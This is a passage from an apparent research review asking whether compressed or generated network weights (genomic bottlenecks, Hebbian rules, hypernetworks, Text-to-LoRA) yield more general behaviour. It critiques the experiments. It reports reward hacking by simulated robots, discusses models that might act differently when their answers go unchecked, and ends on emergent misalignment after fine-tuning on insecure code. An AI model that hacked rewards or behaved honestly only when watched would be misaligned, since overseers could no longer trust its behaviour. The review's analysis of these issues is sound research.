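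This shows that a very short description can specify a policy that plays these games about as well as the ordinary network. It doesn't show how complex that policy had to be. In BeamRider, several hundred games of training only doubled the ordinary network's initial score, so a fairly crude strategy might have been enough. The researchers also didn't report tests with altered rules or new enemies, which could have distinguished a general way of playing from habits that suit one game.

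The most relevant experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns reward for running forward and loses some for using force. Its policy takes in 17 numbers describing the body's position and movement, and sets the force at each of six joints. After several thousand episodes, ordinary agents sometimes ran normally, but more often they tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs. These methods often earned about as much reward as running. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets the reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

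Agents with weights from a g-network ran normally from their first episode. Shuvaev and colleagues saw none of the tumbling and flipping, and took this as a sign that compression made the agents less likely to overfit.

This result is encouraging if we hope that compression will favour the intended behaviour. The reward was compatible with both running and sliding, much as the reward in CoinRun was compatible with both getting the coin and going right. The compressed cheetahs ran, as their designers wanted, perhaps because a regular stride is easier to describe than a long slide that needs constant correction. Nobody measured the description length of either behaviour, so this explanation is a guess.

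Shuvaev and colleagues then increased gravity by 50% without first retraining the agents. The compressed agents performed poorly at first but improved over several hundred episodes. Uncompressed agents that had trained in normal gravity improved much more slowly. Shuvaev and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' habit of sliding, which works in normal gravity but not in heavier gravity, so an agent has to unlearn it before it can learn to run.

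The compressed agents' poor initial performance in the new gravity counts against a general disposition. They had learned to run in one gravity. This made them a good starting point for learning to run in another, but that is useful only if somebody notices the failure and provides more training. That training could also adjust every weight separately, so the improvement came from a directly encoded network with good initial weights.

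### How much of the cheetah's gait is due to compression?

HalfCheetah had the least compression of all the experiments, at 4.9-fold. Its policy network had only 6,092 parameters, and the genome had around 1,240. The learning curves came from four training runs, and the main text doesn't report how many agents used each way of moving. If half of all ordinary agents ran normally, four compressed agents would all do so by chance one time in 16. Ordinary agents more typically tumbled or slid, so the chance is lower than that, but four runs is still a small sample.

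The main text also compares the bottleneck only with uncompressed agents, not with another regulariser such as a penalty on large weights. A smaller ordinary network would be another useful comparison. One with two hidden layers of 25 units has 1,256 parameters, almost the same number as the genome. If it also ran normally, the small number of parameters would be enough to explain the result, without any contribution from generating the weights from labels.

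The training procedure may also matter. In each round, the g-network replaces the p-network's weights with approximations, so every weight becomes slightly wrong. If balancing on the head needs precise weights, these errors will repeatedly disrupt it, while a gait that tolerates errors will survive. Hinton and van Camp's method of adding random noise to the weights could then produce normal running without any generator. The compressed agent's "first episode" also came after repeated rounds of training and restarting, and restarts alone might help an agent escape a bad habit.

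Under any of these alternatives, the result would still matter, because it would offer a way to get the intended behaviour without changing the reward. But the benefit would come from having few parameters, from noise, or from restarts, so the result wouldn't support a claim specific to policies from a compressed generator.

### A hundred networks from one genome

A later version of the method lets researchers check whether a network that does well in one situation also does well in another. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues sort neurons into types and learn an average weight and a spread for each pair of types. They then draw each weight at random using these values, so one genome can produce any number of different networks. For example, with 1,024 neurons in each of two layers and 256 types, 2 × 256²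 = 131,072 numbers describe 1,024² = 1,048,576 weights, which is 8-fold compression.

On digits and photographs, the random version did better than the original method at high compression and worse at low compression. On HalfCheetah, it earned only about 45% of an ordinary agent's reward even with no compression, when there were as many types as hidden neurons. The loss at that setting must come from the randomness or some other part of the method.

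Lachi and colleagues trained one genome to control a four-legged "ant" and generated 100 networks from that genome. They tested each network on the normal body and on one with longer legs, with no further training. The networks that did better with normal legs usually did better with long legs too (correlation 0.64). They then did the same with a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground and on stairs, where the correlation was 0.065, indistinguishable from zero.

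The contrast resembles Hartshorne and May's results with schoolchildren, who were far more consistent on similar tests than on different ones. A longer leg changes the task little, while stairs may require different movements from rough ground. Lachi and colleagues describe the networks as specialists, some good on stairs and others on rough ground, and argue that this variety helps a population survive in a changing world.

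But the correlations reflect only differences between the networks. All 100 robot controllers came from the same genome, so any walking skill that it gave to all of them equally would raise every score without affecting the correlations. The networks may share a general skill and also have random specialities. Lachi and colleagues don't report the same correlations for 100 ordinary networks, so the specialisation may have nothing to do with compression. Their account of the training is also inconsistent. They write in the text that they trained the robot's genome on all terrains, but in the caption to the results that they trained it only on stairs. Rough ground was a new situation for these networks only if the caption is right.

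### Withstanding damage to the weights

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of robustness. Their network reads a stream of binary digits and has to remember the recent ones. In one task, it reports whether an odd number of the last n digits were 1s, for every n from 2 up to a limit N. In the other, it compares the latest digit with earlier ones.

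The network is a chain of identical modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. The first module learns the task for n = 2. Once its accuracy passes 98%, the program adds a copy of it to handle n = 3, and so on. The copies share the same internal connections, and only the output connections and the links between modules continue to train. With 80 neurons per module and N = 40, there are 38 sets of links with 80² = 6,400 weights each, or 243,200 in all.

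Hamidi and colleagues trained these links in two ways. One adjusted every link weight directly. The other used a small generator, which took in the numbers identifying the two neurons and the module and returned the weight. They sent the error signal straight through to the generator, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues alternated between learning weights and approximating them. Some generators were slow to start improving, depending on their random starting weights, but most caught up. Both methods solved equally difficult tasks, and for large modules the generator needed far fewer trainable parameters.

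The generated links were much more regular. The weights feeding one module had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.90 with those feeding another, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. The generator repeated roughly one pattern of links along the whole chain. Tonelli and Mouret found this kind of reuse in networks that were good general learners.

To test robustness, Hamidi and colleagues added random changes to the link weights after training and measured the networks' accuracy. Larger modules withstood the changes better under both methods. In modules with fewer than 60 neurons, generated links withstood them significantly better than directly trained ones.

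Hamidi and colleagues changed the weights in both kinds of network by the same absolute amount, although the weights differed in scale between the two. If the generated weights were larger, the same change would be a smaller fraction of them, which alone could make those networks look more robust. Repeating the comparison with changes proportional to the weights would settle this.

Even if the advantage is real, it isn't evidence that the networks behave well in new situations. The test damages the network but keeps the situation the same, whereas testing a disposition requires putting an intact network in a new situation. Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply on a tape, could survive a lot of damage if it held three copies of the tape and went by the majority, but it would still have no reply once the conversation ran past the hour that the tape covers. An electronic calculator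 can add numbers that nobody has added before, yet one broken component can ruin it. Robustness can also preserve bad behaviour, since an agent that lies whenever nobody will check its answers will keep doing so after damage if its network is robust.

The two kinds of robustness are linked in theory, because a network that withstands random changes to its weights has a shorter description and therefore a better compression bound. But here the bound would cover only new streams of random digits, not a longer memory task or a different kind of input.

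A more relevant test would be to have the generator produce the next set of links, for n = 41, without further training. If it had learned a general rule for linking modules, the rule should apply to one more module. The present design doesn't allow this test. Instead of treating a module's number as a quantity, the generator learns a separate code for each module during training, so it would have no meaningful code for a new one.

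## Compressing the rules of growth and learning

A generator can also specify learning rules and leave the weights to experience. The rule in Najarro and Risi's four-legged robot is Hebbian, which means that it uses only the activity of the two neurons that a connection joins. Each weight starts at random, and at every step it changes by

Δw = η(A·oᵢ·oⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D).

The A term depends on the product of the two neurons' activities, the B term on the sender's activity, oᵢ, and the C term on the receiver's activity, oⱼ. D changes the weight by the same amount at every step, regardless of activity, and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, A is 1 and the other coefficients are zero, activities of 0.8 and 0.5 raise the weight by 0.04, while activities of 0.8 and −0.5 lower it by 0.04.

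If every connection has its own rule, D alone can specify a fixed network. With A, B and C at zero, a weight that starts at w₀ becomes w₀ + tηD after t steps. The robot's starting weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so if ηD is 0.05, the weight is about 4 after 80 steps and its random starting value hardly matters. A list of 12,288 rules could therefore do no more than specify 12,288 weights. Palm and colleagues similarly questioned how far such a network had learned to learn, since each rule might just encode the behaviour of one particular connection.

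Sharing rules closes this loophole. D changes two connections with the same rule by the same amount, so any lasting difference between them has to come from their random starting weights or from the activity of their neurons. Experience therefore has to account for most of the difference.

The weights at any moment then depend on the learning rules and on everything the robot has sensed so far, so they may have no short description even though the rules do. Two agents with identical rules could behave quite differently after different experiences, and a general way of learning, like the one Tonelli and Mouret looked for in their Skinner box, needn't produce a general way of acting.

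### Two routes to 384 rules

Learning rules made the robot somewhat more robust even when connections didn't share them. Najarro and Risi trained it with a normal body and with a damaged right front leg, then tested it with a damaged left front leg. With fixed network weights, the robot walked 1,604 units with the normal body but only 68 with the new damage. With one learning rule per connection, it walked 1,051 and 452 units. These figures come from the best robots of a single evolutionary run, and performance on the new damage varied a lot.

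Palm and colleagues expected fewer rules to do better still, following Zador's suggestion that a small genome acts as a regulariser. Evolution adjusted the rules and their assignment to connections at the same time. For each robot, the program drew every connection's rule at random, using probabilities that evolution was supposed to sharpen. They trained robots on four bodies and tested them on a fifth, with longer front legs. With 96 shared rules, the robots covered almost no distance on any of the five. Palm and colleagues then tried versions with 384, 192, 48 and 1 rule on the normal body alone, an easier task, and none averaged more than 3 units. Robots with one rule per connection averaged 928 on that body, even though they also had to train on three others.

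The probabilities had stayed almost equal throughout, so each connection's rule was still chosen nearly at random. A rule that helped at one joint in one trial could act on an unrelated connection in the next, which made it hard for evolution to identify good rules. Without good rules, evolution also had no basis for selecting one assignment over another. Palm and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Choosing the assignment at random, without trying to learn it, worked better, though still much worse than one rule per connection. The best result, only 555, came from an optimiser that scales its steps separately for each parameter.

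The robot couldn't walk even with the body it trained on, so this failure isn't evidence that shared rules generalise badly to other bodies.

In *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules* (2021), Joachim Winther Pedersen and Sebastian Risi instead started with many rules and merged them down to 384. Each of the 12,288 connections began with its own rule, so there was no need to learn which rule each connection should use. As evolution went on, they repeatedly grouped similar rules, replaced each group with a single rule and continued to evolve the smaller set. This reduced the number of rule parameters from 61,440 to 1,920. Training used only the standard robot body, but on 30 slightly different bodies, robots with merged rules did better than robots with unmerged rules.

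Palm and colleagues had also tried 384 rules for a network of the same size, and their robots hadn't moved, so the number of rules can't explain the difference. The connections that Pedersen and Risi made share a rule already had similar rules that worked. Palm and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that a large set of rules may give evolution more chances to start from something useful, just as a large network is often easier to train than the small one that pruning leaves. The theoretical argument for short descriptions concerns which policies a small generator can express, but a search confined to small generators may never find the good ones.

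But Pedersen and Risi found that networks with fixed weights did as well on the new bodies when trained with noisy inputs. Compression was thus one regulariser among several, and adding noise is much simpler than evolving and merging thousands of rules. Merging may work partly by adding noise, as repeatedly approximating the weights may have done for the simulated cheetah.

Neither experiment could also show robots adapting to a changed reward. Palm and colleagues point out that the robots can't do this because they never observe their reward while they walk. For example, a robot that can find a new way to move forward with a longer leg still can't discover that it should now move backward.

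### A rule made from two neurons

The problem of assigning rules disappears if each connection's rule follows from the neurons at its ends. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, gave each neuron a few numbers and multiplied them to get the coefficients. For example,

Aᵢⱼ = uᵢ·vⱼ,

where uᵢ belongs to the sending neuron and vⱼ to the receiving one. B, C and D work the same way. Changing uᵢ alters the rule for every connection that leaves neuron i, so an exception for a single connection is hard to make.

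Their main network had 15 inputs and 64 hidden neurons, with 64 × 64 + 15 × 64 = 5,056 connections that could learn. Separate rules would need 4 × 5,056 = 20,224 coefficients. The decomposed version needs 4 × (64 + 64) + 4 × (15 + 64) = 828, which makes it a compressed generator without any hidden record of which connection uses which rule. (The agents also had 519 other evolved parameters.)

Wang and colleagues tested the agents in random mazes. An agent sees only the nine squares around it and gets eight attempts at each maze, so it can explore at first and use what it has learned later. Unlike the walking robots, it receives its last reward as an input. On 2,048 new mazes of each size, the decomposed rules did at least as well as separate rules. The best fixed-weight network with a memory did slightly better than the agents with learning rules in the smallest mazes, but worse in the larger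 ones. Wang and colleagues also tried merging separate rules down to the same number of parameters, which worked less well in the small and medium mazes. However, they merged the rules only once, while Pedersen and Risi merged theirs in stages.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller network with no sharing, a comparison missing from the experiments with the simulated cheetah. It had 16 hidden neurons, a separate rule for each connection and 2,119 evolved parameters. It did very well in the small and medium mazes and reasonably well in the large ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having few parameters to evolve, however the number is reduced. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large set of parameters may be harder to search or more likely to overfit the training mazes, and their results don't separate these explanations. But agents with only 707 or 809 parameters did significantly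 worse.

The same program generated the training mazes and the new test mazes. *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) describes a harder test, with uneven ground, altered bodies and a move from simulation towards real conditions. A Hebbian network matched the other controllers in training conditions and did better in the new ones. It had about as many evolved parameters as one of the others, a recurrent network called an LSTM, but about ten times as many values that could change while the robot moved. The paper's hypothesis is that this higher ratio of changeable values to evolved parameters explains the advantage. If so, a developer could get the same benefit by giving the agent more changeable values, without shortening the evolved description.

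### Three insects out of eight

Biologists face a version of the same question. Natural selection favours only what works now, yet some lineages seem ready to adapt to conditions they have never met. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris et al., 2017) simulates a network of genes that turns an embryo into an adult. The adults resemble insects with four parts, such as front wings and antennae. Each part has two useful states, which gives 16 combinations. Keeping only one pattern from each pair of exact opposites leaves a family of eight.

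Selection favoured only three of the eight insects, one at a time, switching between them at regular intervals. Kouvaris and colleagues then froze the interactions between genes, started development from 5,000 random embryos and recorded which adults appeared. A network that had memorised its past targets would produce only those three insects, while one that had learned the regularity behind them would produce all eight.

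What the network produced depended strongly on how often the target switched. When the target switched every two generations, the network produced a single compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. At 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and, less often, three insects that selection had never rewarded. It did not produce the whole family at any switching speed. At moderate speeds, the match to the whole family improved at first, then got worse as the network became better at reproducing the three targets.

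Adding random noise to the targets helped a little, but only delayed memorising. A penalty on the squared strength of each connection prevented further memorising and gave a similar family of insects. A penalty on the absolute strength of each connection, which pushes weak connections all the way to zero, produced the whole family.

Some arithmetic may explain why. Traits within a part always go together, so the connections between them reflect a real relation. Each training insect scores +1 for a pair of different parts if both are in their first state or both in their second, and −1 otherwise. Three such scores can't add up to zero, so any two parts will look related after three examples, although they are independent across the full set of combinations. If the scores don't all agree, this false relation is a third as strong as a real one. A penalty on absolute strength shrinks every connection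 by the same amount, so the false relations disappear first. A penalty on squared strength shrinks strong connections more and leaves the weak ones in place. But if two parts had matched in all three insects, the false relation would have been as strong as a real one, and neither penalty could have separated them.

The penalty on using interactions between traits also has to be the right strength. With a weight of 0.22, the network produced the whole family, but at 0.4 it learned nothing useful. The network was not a compressed generator, since it had an adjustable interaction for every pair of traits, far more numbers than it takes to describe one insect. Its generality came from the penalty.

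All eight insects use the same parts, so the unseen ones are new combinations of those parts. The same training would be a handicap outside this family of insects. Before evolution, a random embryo was equally likely to develop into any pattern, but the best evolved network produced almost nothing outside the family. If a new environment favoured half a pair of wings, this network would be worse prepared than one that had never evolved. Past evolution helps only if the new environment shares the structure that the network learned from the old ones.

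### When the simple response is wrong

The insects show what a lineage can produce, but a disposition is how one individual responds to new conditions. *How to fit in* (Brun-Usan, Thies and Watson, 2020) tested such responses in simulated cells. Each cell receives three on-or-off signals and must switch one gene on or off in response, so a complete policy covers eight combinations of signals. In the main test of connection costs, selection rewarded the right response to only four of them.

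When the right policy was simple, such as following a single signal, the evolved cells did better than chance in the four unseen situations, and a penalty on connections improved their responses further, up to a point. The cells did worse than chance when the right policy was complex, and the penalty lowered their performance further. A cell that memorised the four rewarded responses and guessed the others would average six correct out of eight. With complex policies and a high penalty, the evolved cells' total fell towards four.

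A smaller case shows how a preference for simplicity can be worse than guessing. Suppose a cell has two signals and has learned to switch its gene off when both are on, and on when only the first is on. The simplest policy that fits is to switch the gene on exactly when the second signal is off. If the right policy is to switch the gene on when exactly one signal is on, the simple policy is wrong in both of the situations the cell hasn't learned.

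Brun-Usan and colleagues found the source of the preference by generating about 100,000 random gene networks. Most didn't respond to the signals at all, and simple responses were about ten times as common as complex ones. Other researchers found a similar bias towards simple functions in ordinary neural networks. Here too, penalizing connections strengthens an existing bias, which helps only when the environment matches that bias.

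### Growing the network itself

A short description can also control how a network develops. *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023) puts a copy of the same small program in every neuron. Growth can start from a single neuron. At each stage, neurons exchange information with their neighbours, and the program determines which of them divide. It also sets the weight between two neurons based on their internal states. Because all neurons share one program, the number of trained parameters doesn't increase as the network grows.

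Najarro and colleagues used these programs for tasks such as recognising digits, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and described the results as competitive but not as good as the best methods. They wanted to find out whether such networks could grow and work at all, so good scores don't show that the resulting policies are more general.

Too much sharing can stop the networks from working. *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* (2024) reports that developmental programs are prone to unstable training and that diversity among neurons is an important remedy. Neurons with the same program and the same internal state have no basis for doing different jobs. The improved method gives the starting neurons distinct states, which their descendants inherit, and makes neurons inhibit their neighbours when they divide. With these additions, the programs could handle three-dimensional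 walking and manipulation. A shared program still needs some source of difference among its neurons, just as shared learning rules need different patterns of activity.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) combined growth with learning. A genome of 54 numbers controls simulated chemicals that spread across a grid and guide cells as they divide and connect. One of the illustrated networks has only 13 connections, fewer than the numbers in its genome. Networks that evolved to balance a pole typically had about 330 connections, or about six for each number in the genome.

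Medvid and colleagues grew networks from 50,000 random genomes, without evolution, and 4.7% could balance a pole reasonably well. When they instead wired networks at random, with as many neurons and connections as the successful ones, only 0.56% could. The growth process evidently produces useful wiring more often than chance does, but some of the gap may be due to the weights, which were weaker over longer distances in the grown networks and unrelated to distance in the random ones.

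Medvid and colleagues then let the grown networks learn through a rule with two numbers, a learning rate and a rate of decay, shared by every connection. The best values differed greatly from network to network. Among networks that were already fairly good, 93% improved when the values were chosen separately for each network. With the best single setting for all networks, 86% of that group's average gain disappeared. For randomly wired networks of similar ability, only 40% of the gain disappeared. So a rule can apply to every connection in a network and still be specific to that network.

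Learning did help when conditions changed. Medvid and colleagues doubled gravity partway through a trial and switched learning on only then. The networks still got about two-thirds of the benefit they got from learning throughout the trial, so they must have adapted to the new gravity. But this result, too, used the best settings for each network, which the researchers found by trying 22 combinations on the changed task. It is therefore an upper limit on what learning could achieve, because a network facing an unexpected change would not have settings tuned to that change.

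This ability to learn didn't improve the results in another task, in which networks had to swing a two-part pendulum upwards while its lower part suddenly doubled in mass. Evolving the two learning numbers along with the 54 growth numbers gave a median score of 0.775, compared with 0.786 for networks that couldn't learn, and took about three times as many generations to reach a good level. The evolved wiring could handle the heavier pendulum without learning. However, the same change occurred in every trial, and learning should have its clearest advantage when the change never occurred during evolution.

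## Hypernetworks that generate policies for many tasks

Most of the generators described so far produce a network for one task. A hypernetwork can also take a description of the task as input and produce a different policy for each task. This is a new reason to expect general behaviour, because policies from the same generator share much of their own description. It is also a reason to expect less general behaviour, because no single set of weights has to handle every situation.

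### From a task description to a policy

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2022), in *Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on groups of related tasks, such as running forwards and running backwards, without telling the robots which task they faced. A network with memory, the task encoder, summarises what the robot has sensed, done and earned so far as a list of ten numbers, e. The hypernetwork then computes

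φ = We + b,

where W is a matrix, b is a fixed list of numbers, and φ contains every weight of the policy. The policy takes in the current sensor readings and chooses an action. Then the encoder updates e, the hypernetwork writes a new φ, and the cycle repeats.

Each weight in φ has ten entries of its own in W and one in b. The default policy has hidden layers of 256, 256 and 128 units, with 256 × 256 + 256 × 128 = 98,304 weights between them. The hypernetwork needs 11 × 98,304 = 1,081,344 numbers to generate these weights, so it does not compress them. The genomic network that generated a digit recogniser was small because it used the same few parameters to compute every weight.

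The hypernetwork saves more when there are many tasks. Separate policies for 1,000 tasks would need about 98 million of these weights, 91 times as many numbers as the hypernetwork uses. So a generator can encourage unity in two ways. Each policy must have a short description if the generator is small, and the policies must resemble one another if it serves many tasks, since each is b plus a mixture of the same ten columns of W. *Modular Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey, treats such columns as modules and e as the amount of each to use. But sharing doesn't limit how irregular b and the columns are, so a shared generator could give every task the same set of unrelated habits.

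Sharing also has little effect when there are few tasks. Suppose there are ten, b is zero, and e has a 1 in the position for the current task and zeros elsewhere. Each task then gets its own column of W, which Beck and colleagues point out is the same as training ten separate policies. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) describes the ability to learn a distinct function for each condition as a strength of hypernetworks, and links their practical success to the use of large generators to produce small networks.

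Unlike HyperNEAT's generator, this hypernetwork keeps running while the robot acts, so it is part of the agent. A tendency stored in b could be a common cause of behaviour in every task.

In *Behaviour Distillation*, Lupu, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a very small generator to produce a policy for a single task. They evolved a few invented examples, each pairing a situation with an action, and trained a policy on those examples alone. As few as four were enough for competitive performance in some robot-control tasks. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 sensor readings and six joint forces, four examples contain just 92 numbers, though the full description also includes the training procedure. But in a task where a simulated person has to stand up, the policy exploited an error in the collision physics to launch the body into the air for an extremely high reward. A data set far shorter than one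 episode was therefore enough to specify a reward hack, even though the compressed cheetahs that ran normally had suggested that a short description might discourage reward hacking.

### Testing hypernetworks on new robot tasks

Beck and colleagues compared their hypernetwork with a standard agent. The standard agent has the same kind of task encoder, but it uses one set of policy weights for every task and receives e as an extra input. The hardest tests used a simulated robot arm. In one, the agent had to pick up an object and place it at a goal whose position varied. In the other, the agent trained on ten tasks, such as pushing a ball or opening a window, and then attempted five different ones. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and it includes two ways of setting the hypernetwork's starting weights.

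| Agent | Pick and place, training | Pick and place, test | Ten training tasks | Five new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.4 | 4.4 | 33.8 | 10.2 |
| Hypernetwork, earlier initialisation | 24.3 | 25.5 | 36.0 | 28.4 |
| Hypernetwork, new initialisation | 45.3 | 42.9 | 32.0 | 23.9 |

The gain on picking and placing is large, but it is just as large in training, so the hypernetwork was better at learning the task rather than at generalising from it. The spread of the scores suggests that about four of its ten runs learned the task almost perfectly and the rest hardly at all. The baseline may also be too low, because Beck and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 29% that earlier researchers had reported for the standard agent.

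All three agents did about equally well in training, but on the five new tasks the hypernetworks succeeded more than twice as often as the standard agent. We would expect this if generating the weights made behaviour more general. However, each agent's success rate is an average of only three runs. In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for the new initialisation with different random seeds. The original runs had scored 12.5%, 25.7% and 33.6%, and the new ones scored 32.8%, 3.3% and 18.9%. The average over all six is 21%, still about double the standard agent's, but the scores vary so much that the advantage could be luck.

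Even if the advantage is real, compression can't explain it, because the hypernetwork is the larger model. How the starting weights are set matters much more. When a simulated cheetah had to run forwards or backwards, the hypernetwork got a return of 378 with a common initialisation method and 2,300 with Beck and colleagues' new method. The standard agent got 2,104. The new method sets W to zero and b to the weights of an ordinary untrained policy, so every task starts with the same policy, and training adds differences between tasks where they help.

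The same initialisation also helped FiLM, which keeps one set of policy weights and generates only the numbers that rescale and shift the units' activity. It raised FiLM's success rate on picking and placing from 5.5% to 34.2%, compared with 42.9% for the full hypernetwork.

The 2023 study also tested whether the hypernetwork did better because the policy it generates receives the current sensor readings directly. In the simplest agents with memory, the policy receives only a summary of what has happened so far. When Beck and colleagues gave such an agent the same direct access, it improved, and matched the hypernetwork in two of the environments they compared. The hypernetwork still did better in the others, so generating weights seems to have some benefit of its own. But most of these environments drew training and test tasks from the same range, such as target speeds between 0 and 3. The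 results show that hypernetworks learn well, but they don't establish whether the resulting behaviour holds in new kinds of situation.

### Recombining learned parts

A generator that has learned the right parts could handle a new task by combining them in a new way. In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) worked out when this should succeed. They built a "teacher" hypernetwork with a fixed set of modules, each a list of weights, and made each task by adding up a few of them. A "student" hypernetwork saw examples of inputs and outputs from each task, but never the modules or how they were combined.

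They proved that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit to the training tasks, the student can handle every combination under three main conditions:

- **Coverage.** Each module must appear in at least one training task.
- **Connection.** The training tasks must link all the modules, directly or through other modules.
- **Capacity.** The student must have the same number of modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

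The least obvious requirement is that the training tasks connect all the modules. Suppose there are six modules and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has trained on every module, but it will probably fail when a task combines 1 with 6. A network computes the same thing whatever order its hidden neurons are in, so the student may have learned modules 1 to 3 with one order and modules 4 to 6 with another. Adding module 1 to module 6 then combines weights that belong to different neurons. Training on 3 with 4 as well forces all six modules into a consistent order. Training on those five pairs is then enough for the student to handle all 63 possible combinations of modules.

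Schug and colleagues also ran tests with limited data, using eight modules and giving each task one or two of them. On combinations left out of training, their best hypernetwork was 96% accurate, while two methods without modules reached about 60%. When every training task used only one module, so that nothing linked the modules, the hypernetwork's accuracy fell to 27%, below the other methods' 47% and 56%. When a task combined all eight modules, a hypernetwork trained on one or two at a time was 33% accurate, compared with 58% for the methods without modules and 61% for a simpler, linear hypernetwork. The generality was therefore limited to a particular kind of new task, and on other kinds the more flexible hypernetwork did worse than networks with no special structure.

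Of these results, the capacity condition comes closest to supporting compression. A student with more modules than training tasks could use one module per task, fit every task perfectly, and learn nothing about what the tasks share. In the experiments, a little spare capacity helped training. But when tasks either included a module or left it out, a lot of spare capacity made the student worse at recovering the teacher's modules, and a standard penalty on large weights didn't help. When tasks could include modules in any proportion, spare capacity did no visible harm.

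It did no visible harm in two small grid worlds either. In one, an agent's preferences for coloured objects were sums of up to three of eight preference modules. Given demonstrations by an ideal agent with a new combination of modules, the hypernetwork predicted the value of each action better than the methods without modules did. The resulting agent has a general ability to work out and apply preferences, but the preferences change from task to task, and nothing in the experiment required it to keep one throughout.

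The form of the task description also affects how well a hypernetwork handles new tasks. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) studied puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms a row of cells, and used a hypernetwork to generate a solver from examples of the rule. When the hypernetwork was also given a label for each rule, it did better on familiar rules but worse on unseen ones. A label lets the generator store a separate answer for each rule, much as in the ten-column case above, whereas examples contain information it can use for a rule with no label. Ordinary language models may already reuse parts in a similar way. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* shows that attention, the mechanism by which these models combine information from different words, has the mathematical form of a hypernetwork, and that it reuses internal codes learned in training to handle new combinations of subtasks.

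### Generators that learn from finished networks

Some generators train on a collection of finished networks, as an image generator trains on pictures, and then produce new sets of weights. The order of the neurons is a problem here too, because even ten hidden neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does.

A generator of this kind may memorise the networks it was trained on. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Zeng and colleagues of four earlier weight generators. The generators largely reproduced networks from their training collections, or blends of them. Adding noise to trained weights or averaging them worked at least as well for producing networks that were both accurate and new.

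Later work tried to avoid this. Some earlier collections were snapshots from a single training run, so their members were very similar to begin with. *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) usually used 100 networks, each trained from a different random start. Piven and colleagues used up to 100,000 independently trained networks and a generator unaffected by the order of the neurons. They compared generated and real networks on accuracy, overlap in mistakes, and similarity of weights. Together, these measures can distinguish a new, working network from a copy, which would be too similar to a network in the collection, and from a broken network, which would be inaccurate. The generated networks closely resembled independently trained ones on all three measures together, which is good evidence that weight generators don't have to copy.

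But the aim is still to match the collection. If every network in it had learned, like the CoinRun agent, to run to the right instead of getting the coin, a perfect weight generator would produce more networks that do the same.

### Adapters written on request

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Its hypernetwork generates a low-rank adapter for a task in one step from a plain-English description. The three versions of the hypernetwork have 55 million, 34 million and 5 million parameters, according to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*. One adapter has about 3.4 million, according to Knowledge Space's *Text-to-LoRA (Sakana AI)*, so even the smallest hypernetwork is larger than an adapter. It compresses only in the sense that it can replace a large collection of adapters. For example, 300 adapters would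 have about a billion parameters, 19 times as many as the largest version.

The hypernetwork can learn by copying existing adapters or by training directly on the tasks. Direct training scored 4.5 points higher, which the researchers attribute to better grouping of similar tasks. This suggests that sharing a generator helps more when it doesn't also have to reproduce the details of separately trained adapters.

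*LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports an average score of 67.7% for the generated adapters, compared with 55.8% for the unmodified language model and 60.6% for the same model with the task description in its prompt. A single adapter trained on many tasks at once, which is the most relevant comparison, scored 66.3%, so generating a separate adapter for each task gained only 1.4 points. The generated adapters are still specialised, since performance fell when Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork a description that didn't match the task.

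Newer systems tailor the model more finely. *SHINE* (2026) turns a passage of text into an adapter, so that the model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. *vSFT* (2026) updates an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's spoken or written feedback. The method in *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) can write a different adapter for every query. For a query x, the model's weights become

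θₓ = θ + H(x),

where θ is the original model and H is the hypernetwork. A shared tendency could still come from θ or from something H adds every time. But H can also change the model's behaviour in response to any feature of the query that it detects, including signs that nobody will check the answer.

An ordinary network can respond to such signs too, but generated adapters make the problem easier to miss. If a researcher generates one adapter and tests it on thousands of questions, the model may be honest in every case because the adapter was generated from a description of a task in which honesty was rewarded. A better test would keep the questions the same and vary the description, including details that shouldn't affect whether an answer is true.

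## Small updates and broad changes in language models

An adapter produced by ordinary training can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the adapter's training examples. Researchers have repeatedly trained language models to behave badly in one narrow way, then tested their behaviour in other contexts. In these experiments, only the change to the network is compact, not the network itself.

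### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each answer contained an undisclosed security flaw that the user hadn't asked for. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from a model.

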